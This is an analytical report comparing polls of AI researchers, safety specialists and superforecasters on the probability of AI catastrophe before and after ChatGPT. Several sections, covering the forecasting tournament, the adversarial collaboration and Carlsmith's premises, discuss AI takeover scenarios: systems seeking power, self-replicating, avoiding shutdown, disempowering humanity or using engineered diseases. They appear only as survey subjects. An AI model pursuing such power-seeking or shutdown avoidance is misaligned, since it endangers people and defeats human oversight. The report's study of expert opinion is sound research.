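| Thought less, "extremely good" | 68% | 10% | No |
| Thought less, "extremely bad" | 34% | 5% | Yes |

The two tables may divide respondents slightly differently, since some had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought. Adding these respondents to one of the groups in the table of medians could remove the conflict for that group, but not for the other.

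The 71% also conflicts with the survey's main result. It comes from 1,113 people, so about 790 of them would have answered above 10%. About 211 of the 621 who had thought less would have done the same, for a total of about 1,001. But only about 1,022 people in the whole survey gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or more. It is not believable that the remaining 21 include everyone who answered exactly 10%, a very popular answer, plus everyone above 10% among the roughly 970 other respondents.

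All of this would make sense if the 41% and the 71% were swapped by mistake and "greater than 10%" meant "at least 10%", as it does elsewhere in the paper. Then 71% of those who had thought more would have given "extremely good" at least 10%, which fits their median of 15%, and 41% would have given "extremely bad" at least 10%, which fits their median of 5%. The other group's figures would fit too. The combined share for "extremely bad" across the two groups would be 38.5%, close to the 38% for the whole survey.

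The earlier preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same numbers in the same two tables, so it can't confirm the swap. The public data could, and the 71% should not be used until someone checks. The difference is probably 41% against 34%, which is too large to be explained by chance but far too small to call a split. This agrees with Grace's statement in AI Impacts' FAQ that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". On the direct extinction question, the median was 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

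Even this smaller difference could mean either that thinking about the subject makes people more worried or that worried people think about it more. Grace and colleagues raise both possibilities, but surveying each person only once can't distinguish between them.

### No group comparison from before ChatGPT

All of these differences in catastrophe estimates come from 2023 alone, so they don't show whether the groups had moved apart or closer together since 2022. Grace and colleagues report only one regional comparison for all three surveys, and it covers when respondents expected HLMI, not how likely they thought catastrophe was. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America, so this gap existed well before ChatGPT. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than respondents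 from all other regions combined.

Someone could run the missing comparisons on the 2022 data, but the results would be imprecise. If the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question that year split evenly into two groups, the gap between the groups in the share answering 10% or more would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The gap would have to widen or narrow by about 9 points between 2022 and 2023 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the corrected figures are right, that is more than the whole 2023 gap between people who had thought a lot about the subject and people who had thought little about it.

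## Other polls of AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

The mean catastrophe estimate fell between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, either because opinions changed or because different people answered. A poll by another team that put the same question to the same kind of researcher would help show which. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on when machines would match or outdo human workers, the oldest from 1972. Polls about catastrophe are much rarer, and most of those since ChatGPT collect opinions about AI rather than probabilities.

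### An early version of the five-outcome question

Müller and Bostrom asked an early version of the five-outcome question in a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The labels were nearly the same as in the later surveys, except that the example of "extremely bad" was existential catastrophe instead of human extinction. On average, respondents put 18% on the worst outcome, twice the mean in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

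That 18% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought, because the four groups differed so much. The mean was 24% among people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the breadth of human ability, and 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. These two groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers. The mean was 8% among the most-cited authors in AI, 29 of whom replied, and 6% among 26 members of the Greek AI association.

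The same question produced estimates four times as high in one group as in another. The most-cited authors' average of 8% is based on 29 answers and could easily be off by five points, but it is close to the 9% from published authors in 2023 and gives no sign of a large change among mainstream researchers over that decade.

### A near-repeat in 2019

Zhang and colleagues came much closer to repeating the AI Impacts survey. They wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two machine learning conferences that AI Impacts also used in 2016 and 2022, and received 524 replies. Most people answered in September and October 2019, but a technical error had removed some questions for part of the sample, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. The catastrophe figures come from the 373 people who answered the relevant question.

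The five outcomes had the same labels as in 2016. The median for "extremely bad" was 2% and the mean was 7%.

The surveys differed mainly in the machines that respondents had to imagine. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI covers every task, but most people in the 2019 survey were asked about machines that only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A researcher could reasonably think such machines less dangerous, which would lower the 2019 estimates.

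Zhang and colleagues could partly check this because a smaller group in the same survey saw the 2016 definition. They found no significant difference in overall outlook between the two groups and combined their answers. But at most 84 people saw the 2016 definition, so the check could have missed a moderate difference.

The smaller group was a panel of people who had answered the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 of them, and 84 replied. The researchers could match forecasts of when HLMI would arrive for 49 of those who replied. In 2016, these 49 people collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. Three years later, they gave it a 50% chance by 2076.

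With so few people, the 14-year delay was not statistically significant. The result also depended on the question format. Among panel members who estimated probabilities for fixed dates, the change had a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 3% of the time. Among those who gave dates for fixed probabilities, the p-value was 0.86.

Meanwhile, the forecast date barely changed between the full 2016 sample (2058) and the new 2019 sample (2060). (The 2016 date differs from AI Impacts' 2061 because Zhang and colleagues recalculated it with their own method.) If the panel's delay was real, then either its members were unusual or researchers changed their minds in a way that the comparison between samples didn't reveal. Panel members were less likely than the people who dropped out to have studied in Asia as undergraduates (14% versus 29%). That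 may matter, because in 2019, as in the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America.

Zhang and colleagues pooled the panel with the other respondents in all their analyses of the five-outcome question, so their paper does not include a count of the people who raised or lowered their catastrophe estimates between 2016 and 2019.

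### How much estimates varied before ChatGPT

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. All three surveys came before ChatGPT and drew on authors from the same two conferences, so they give an idea of how much the estimates could vary without it.

Zhang and colleagues also turned each person's five probabilities into a single score. They gave "extremely good" 2 points, "on balance good" 1, "more or less neutral" 0, "on balance bad" −1 and "extremely bad" −2, and weighted the points by the probabilities:

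score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(good) − P(bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

A score of 1 is equivalent to certainty that HLMI will be good on balance. Applying the same formula to the mean answers in the later AI Impacts surveys gives scores for 2022 and 2023.

| Five-outcome question | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad": median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad": mean | – | 7% | 14% | 9% |
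| "Extremely good": median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall score | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Number of answers | – | 373 | 559 | 2,704 |

The mean catastrophe estimate doubled from 7% in 2019 to 14% in 2022. Even if the answers varied as much as those means allow, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise was larger than the five-point fall between 2022 and 2023.

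The overall score also fell between 2019 and 2022, from 0.59 to 0.29. One of Zhang and colleagues' charts labels the 2019 score as a median, while the 2022 score is a mean, but this difference cannot explain the whole fall. At least half of the 2019 respondents put 20% or more on "extremely good", so the mean for that outcome was at least 10%. Combining this with the means for the other outcomes gives a 2019 mean score of at least 0.39, which is still above the 2022 score.

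Round numbers alone also don't explain the 2% median. At least half of the 2019 respondents put 2% or less on "extremely bad", while only 42% of the 2023 respondents put less than 5% on it. The share answering below 5% was therefore at least eight points larger in 2019, which is almost three standard errors. The gap was probably wider, since some people in 2019 must have answered 3% or 4%.

It is harder to say why estimates rose between 2019 and 2022. OpenAI released GPT-3 in that period, which may have worried some researchers. A different team ran the 2022 survey, and its stricter definition of HLMI may also have raised the estimates. Because the mean changed a lot between these two surveys of NeurIPS and ICML authors before ChatGPT's release, it is risky to attribute the smaller change that came next to ChatGPT.

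The direction of the change also depends on which survey is used as the "before" measurement. The mean catastrophe estimate in 2023 was five points lower than in 2022 but two points higher than in 2019. The 2022 survey is the better baseline because it used the same definition as the 2023 survey and took place only months before ChatGPT's release. But its mean is the highest of the three, and its sample may have been unusually worried. If so, some of the fall in 2023 was a return to a more typical level.

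The 2019 survey also supports a pattern from the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers expected faster progress without becoming more worried. Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 narrower tasks. They expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034 instead of 2059, even though the 2019 question required that someone had publicly achieved the task, not just that a leading lab could do it. Their median catastrophe estimate was nonetheless lower than in 2016.

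### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, just before AI Impacts started its own survey, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

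One statement was that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

In the same summer, 48% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The two results don't show that NLP researchers were less worried than other AI researchers, because "plausible" doesn't correspond to any particular probability. One person might call a 1% risk plausible, and another might keep the word for things that could well happen. The NLP statement also has a deadline and requires AI decisions to be the cause, both of which would reduce agreement. Its comparison to nuclear war would increase agreement, because such a war could fall well short of extinction.

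Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that the 36% figure understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems. A researcher who fears that people will use AI to cause a disaster could therefore have disagreed with the statement.

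Far more respondents, 73%, thought that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. At least about 37% of respondents therefore found a change on that scale plausible but not a catastrophe. Large majorities also thought that NLP research had been good for the world and would continue to be. Like the AI Impacts respondents, many of these researchers were generally hopeful but somewhat concerned about disaster.

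In the 2022 NLP survey, 46% of women found a catastrophe plausible, a larger share than among respondents as a whole. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. The results could differ because NLP researchers differ from other AI researchers, because views changed between 2022 and 2023, or because the NLP statement mentions neither high-level machine intelligence nor extinction.

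### Polls after ChatGPT

Most polls after ChatGPT's release measured opinions other than estimates of catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed a little over 200 computer science professors at leading American universities, in partnership with the news site Axios and Syracuse University. About one in five said AI would definitely stay under human control. The rest were split between those who thought it would probably or definitely escape control and those who thought it probably would not.

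This question is closest in subject to AI Impacts' loss-of-control wording, but a professor could expect people to lose control of some AI systems and then recover. Someone who sees a 40% chance of losing control and someone who sees a 2% chance could both answer "Probably not." Many computer science professors do not work on AI, so they are a different population from authors at AI conferences.

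The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 and found that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the American public. This result can't be converted into an estimate of catastrophic risk, because someone who expects a positive effect can still see a real risk of disaster, as many net optimists did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

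A much larger survey, from University College London (UCL), asked the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries took part. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

The question doesn't support that conclusion. People asked for their biggest worry often name a harm that is likely or already happening, even if they also see a small chance of something far worse. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and of false information spreading at 95% could easily write about the latter. In the 2023 survey that recorded the catastrophe estimates, Grace and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control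 and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

The UCL question shows how researchers rank their worries when nobody has mentioned extinction to them, which a catastrophe estimate cannot show. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says it valued the answers as evidence of how researchers see risk today, not as predictions. If few people bring up extinction unprompted, many of the 5% and 10% answers in other surveys may come from people who seldom think about it. Such answers can be sincere but may be less settled.

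Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the researchers in the UCL survey said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favored pushing ahead. The first group could include researchers who are happy with the current pace, so its size does not measure support for slowing down.

### Two views of AI, or a range of views

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for that disagreement. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but the survey produced no such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that AI experts raised in interviews with the researcher Vael Gates, which began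 in March 2022.

Field describes two groups of experts, based on their answers. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and tends to think that sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

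Field found that certain beliefs go together among researchers. This could be because researchers form two opposed groups, which would be a form of polarization, but it would also happen if they were spread evenly between the two views. Some of the links are weak. Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

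The spread of the answers is a better test. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and 1.4 if they had spread themselves evenly over all five options. It was lower for all nine statements, ranging from 1.0 to 1.3. This rules out two camps at the extremes but not two milder camps, because a group split evenly between 2 and 4 would have a standard deviation of 1.

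In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. They may believe that the risk is real but smaller than the most worried people claim.

Views differed most by profession. The average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 among AI safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. But the sample included only about eight safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field had also taken part in.

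Field also tested respondents' familiarity with ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. People who were already worried may also have sought out the arguments.

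As part of the survey, Field gave each person one of four short texts at random and then asked for the ratings again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The result does suggest that a few minutes of reading the arguments will not make most skeptics worried. Months of news about ChatGPT and the open letters could have had a different effect.

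Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more doubtful than those at leading AI companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

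This contrasts with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where academics and people in industry gave almost the same catastrophe estimates. The two results don't conflict, because the 2023 survey counted any company as "industry", while Field and colleagues interviewed people at the few companies that build the most capable systems. They also asked about a different subject, and their 25 interviewees were hand-picked, so choosing a few different people could have changed the pattern.

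### A majority for slowing down in 2026

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

The closest earlier figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. If the two surveys had used the same question and sampled the same population, support for slower progress would have risen by at least 15 points in three years.

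But until the 2026 figure can be matched to a sample and an exact question, it is evidence of substantial support for slowing down among the people questioned, not of a trend in the field. The 2023 question was about AI progress as a whole, and a researcher might want faster progress in medical AI and still want companies to slow down at the frontier. It also offered the current speed as an answer, which 27% of people chose. Without that option, some of them would have had to choose faster or slower. Who is invited matters at least as much as how the question is asked, as Müller and Bostrom's four groups show.

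Wanting to slow down also doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. People may want slower development because they worry about jobs, concentrated power or security, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may think that is reason enough. Sandle describes the survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is no longer limited to a small group of safety campaigners. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had already found unease about catastrophic risk well beyond that group.

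### Which polls can be compared

Very few of these polls asked the same question of the same population. Only AI Impacts asked the same kind of researcher an identical question about catastrophe before and after ChatGPT. Among other teams' surveys, only the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues comes close, and its only counterparts from after ChatGPT are the AI Impacts surveys. No independent pair of polls can therefore confirm or contradict the change AI Impacts found between 2022 and 2023.

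| Polls compared | One before and one after ChatGPT? | Same question about catastrophe? | Same population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 and AI Impacts 2022 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Impacts 2022 and AI Impacts 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for authors at the two original venues |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) and AI Impacts 2016 or 2022 | No | Nearly: most people saw a different definition of HLMI | Yes |
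| Zhang and colleagues (2019) and AI Impacts 2023 | Yes | Nearly, as above | Yes, for authors at the two original venues |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012 to 2013) and AI Impacts 2016 | No | Nearly: different definition and example | No |
| Michael and colleagues (2022) and AI Impacts 2022 | No | No | No, though some people may belong to both |
| Field (2025) and AI Impacts 2022 | Yes | No | Partly: most people invited were NeurIPS authors |
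| Generation Lab (2023), Pew (2024) or UCL (2025) and AI Impacts 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| The survey in Sandle (2026) and AI Impacts 2023 | No | No: the figures are about pace | Not established |

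## Polls of safety specialists and forecasters

People who work on AI safety may have reacted to ChatGPT differently from AI researchers in general. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a few months or years away, may have too. Both groups estimated the risk of catastrophe before and after ChatGPT, and a few studies polled the same people again.

### Safety specialists in 2021 and 2026

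In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Most of the invitations went to staff at six organizations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Bensinger's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

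| | Bensinger, first question | Bensinger, second question | Summit poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| Outcome | Future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been | Same | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment |
| Cause | Too little technical AI safety research | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted | Any |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
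| Answers | 44 | 44 | 59 |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | about 30% | about 40% | 34% |

The 2026 figures fall between the two sets from 2021, but the questions differ too much to show whether safety specialists changed their minds. The summit question didn't mention AI, so a respondent could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bensinger's questions had no deadline, and one respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than it might have been. Respondents at the summit also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

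Even with identical questions, the small samples make the comparison uncertain. The 2026 answers had a standard deviation of 24 points. If the 2021 answers varied about as much, the difference between the two means has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the means of two random samples of this size would have to differ by more than 9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

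Neither sample was random, which is a bigger problem. The five people who told Bensinger they worked at MIRI averaged 80% on the second question. Without them, the mean drops from 40% to about 35%, almost the same as at the summit in 2026. Adding or removing one organization from the mailing list could therefore look like a change of opinion across the field.

Another survey of safety and strategy researchers, from August 2020, shows how large this effect can be. It asked 75 people for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median was 10% and the mean 23%. Nine months later, Bensinger's second question got a median of 30% and a mean of 40%, even though it excluded deliberate misuse. Both surveys invited people from four of the same organizations, but only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's.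 The surveys also used different answer formats. Whatever the explanation, the median tripled between two surveys of similar people well before ChatGPT, and the differences between 2021 and 2026 are much smaller.

Changes in membership can also shift the mean estimate of any group that people join because they are worried. Suppose 100 safety specialists have a mean catastrophe estimate of 40%. ChatGPT then alarms 100 engineers, who raise their estimates from 5% to 20% and move into AI safety. The mean among specialists drops to 30%, although nobody has become less worried. The mean would rise if specialists who lost interest in the risk left the field.

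The summit's results were also subject to selection bias, because the organizers chose whom to invite. One researcher who commented on the results thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and extinction risk. The organizers replied that a meeting about existential risk will naturally attract people who take it seriously.

Repeated polls at the same summit would be better than a comparison with Bensinger's survey, because the organizers could ask the same question and invite a similar group each time. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the summit, also held a summit in 2023. But both meetings took place after ChatGPT's release, so even asking the same question at each could not have produced an estimate from before it.

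Expected dates for human-level AI and estimates of risk moved separately in the AI Impacts surveys, and they were only weakly related in the summit poll, even among people who think about the subject for a living. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, and differences in expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in estimates.

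### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a much better pre-ChatGPT measurement, at least for forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some in AI and others in nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, instead reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions. Participants worked through four stages, partly in teams, and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for reasons that helped other people forecast better.

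For questions about dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring because it could not wait until as late as 2100 to award prizes for accuracy. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. This method is meant to give participants a reason to think carefully, since they are trying to guess what other careful forecasters will conclude.

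In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Participants also estimated the risk of a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Over 10% killed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (median) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
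| General existential-risk experts (median) | – | – | 4.75% | – |

The AI experts' 3% is slightly lower than the 5% AI Impacts' respondents gave that summer to the general wording of the direct extinction question. But the tournament's question covered only the period up to 2100 and left out disempowerment. Only about 30 AI experts answered it.

The AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, but less than six times theirs for the deaths of more than 10% of people. Hadshar's summary of the teams' discussions suggests one reason for the difference. Forecasters with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those with high estimates replied that there were many possible methods, such as engineered diseases, and that an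 AI might need to succeed only once. The first argument counts strongly against extinction but less against a disaster that most people survive.

The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption.

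Participants could give a low estimate and still think the risk deserved attention. The institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Superforecasters put AI second to nuclear weapons only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the threats.

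### What happened when they read each other's arguments

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion in a forecasting tournament, "neither side materially moved the other's views". An earlier report on the tournament, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), also found large disagreement and minimal convergence.

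The evidence about which group had better judgment is weak. In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of extinction. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar points out that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together a lot. It isn't clear that this skill carries over to predicting what will happen by 2100.

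Months of argument in the tournament, with prizes for persuasion, barely changed people's estimates, which makes it less surprising that the median stayed steady through the year of news that followed ChatGPT. But some readers of the results thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. It covered many threats besides AI, so participants may not have spent long enough on the arguments about AI to absorb them.

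### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested that objection in April and May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

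The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Participants had to summarize their opponents' views, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that they did so well.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, the population stayed below one million for at least a million years.

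| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 27.9 | 23.3 |

The gap between the medians narrowed by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six members of that group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing mistake. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was still more than 150 times the skeptics' median.

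Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had responded to AI risk better than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures had made it seem more likely that the world would slow down AI research. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Nobody in the group raised their estimate, so these three account for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean, and the first alone accounts for more than half.

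So the gap narrowed mostly because of the news. A fourth participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out following the rise of humans. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition, and so may not have become less worried. The last gave no reason.

This is direct evidence that the events of 2023 made some people less worried. Someone who already expected a catastrophe, and expected the world to ignore the danger, could take the open letters about extinction as good news. Something similar may have happened among AI researchers in general, because very high answers on the AI Impacts five-outcome question were almost certainly rarer in 2023 than in 2022. But three people from a different community can't establish that, and people are sometimes wrong about why they changed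 their minds.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would happen after very capable AI arrived. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among skeptics. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

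The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people very unhappy. The concerned group's median was 40%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change people's estimates the most, allowing for how likely each event was. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

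The skeptics said their views would shift if they saw evidence such as an AI system seeking power in harmful ways. Neither general progress in AI abilities nor AI's near-term effects on the economy was a strong crux. This may help explain why, after ChatGPT, AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI sooner but did not become much more worried.

### No panel spans ChatGPT's release

No known study has recorded the same people's answers to the same question about catastrophe both before and after November 2022. This is the main gap in the evidence, though three studies of forecasters come close to filling it.

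The first is the survey that the institute sent to tournament participants after the forecasting closed. Participants answered between November 2022 and February 2023, some before ChatGPT's release and others after it. Comparing the two groups might give a rough measure of ChatGPT's immediate effect, but the published results combine them.

The follow-up also replaced the tournament's question about extinction with two questions, asking how likely AGI was by 2070 and how likely extinction would be if AGI had arrived by then. Hadshar reports a median of 13% for AGI by 2070 among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. Multiplying these by the extinction medians of 1% and 6% gives crude overall estimates of about 0.13% and 1.2%. The same people's earlier medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.225% and 2%.

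Multiplying these medians gives too low an estimate of the overall risk, because it leaves out extinction from AI that falls short of AGI, or from AGI that arrives after 2070. The product of medians also may not equal the median of the products. So these figures don't show that anyone became less worried, but they give no sign of a sharp rise in concern in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release.

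One question, about explosive economic growth by 2100, appeared in both the tournament and the follow-up. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up. The AI experts' median dropped from 25% to 5%, but only five of them answered the question in the tournament, compared with 23 in the follow-up, so the drop is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed experts' views.

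In the second study, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked them to assess a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Carlsmith had broken the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the forecasts that 21 superforecasters made alone in September 2022 and a combined forecast from May 2023.

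| Step | Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters, September 2022 (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| A safe version is much harder to build than an unsafe one that looks attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
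| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six steps | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two rows move in opposite directions, so whether the superforecasters became more worried depends on which measure is used. Their median overall estimate more than tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of their median answers to the individual steps fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. This can happen because the median forecaster on one step may not be the median forecaster on the next, and because some people's overall estimates don't match their own answers to the steps.

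The individual steps show a clearer pattern. By May 2023, the superforecasters thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive by 2070 and safety was harder to achieve, but that the resulting accidents were less likely to grow into a disaster for all of humanity.

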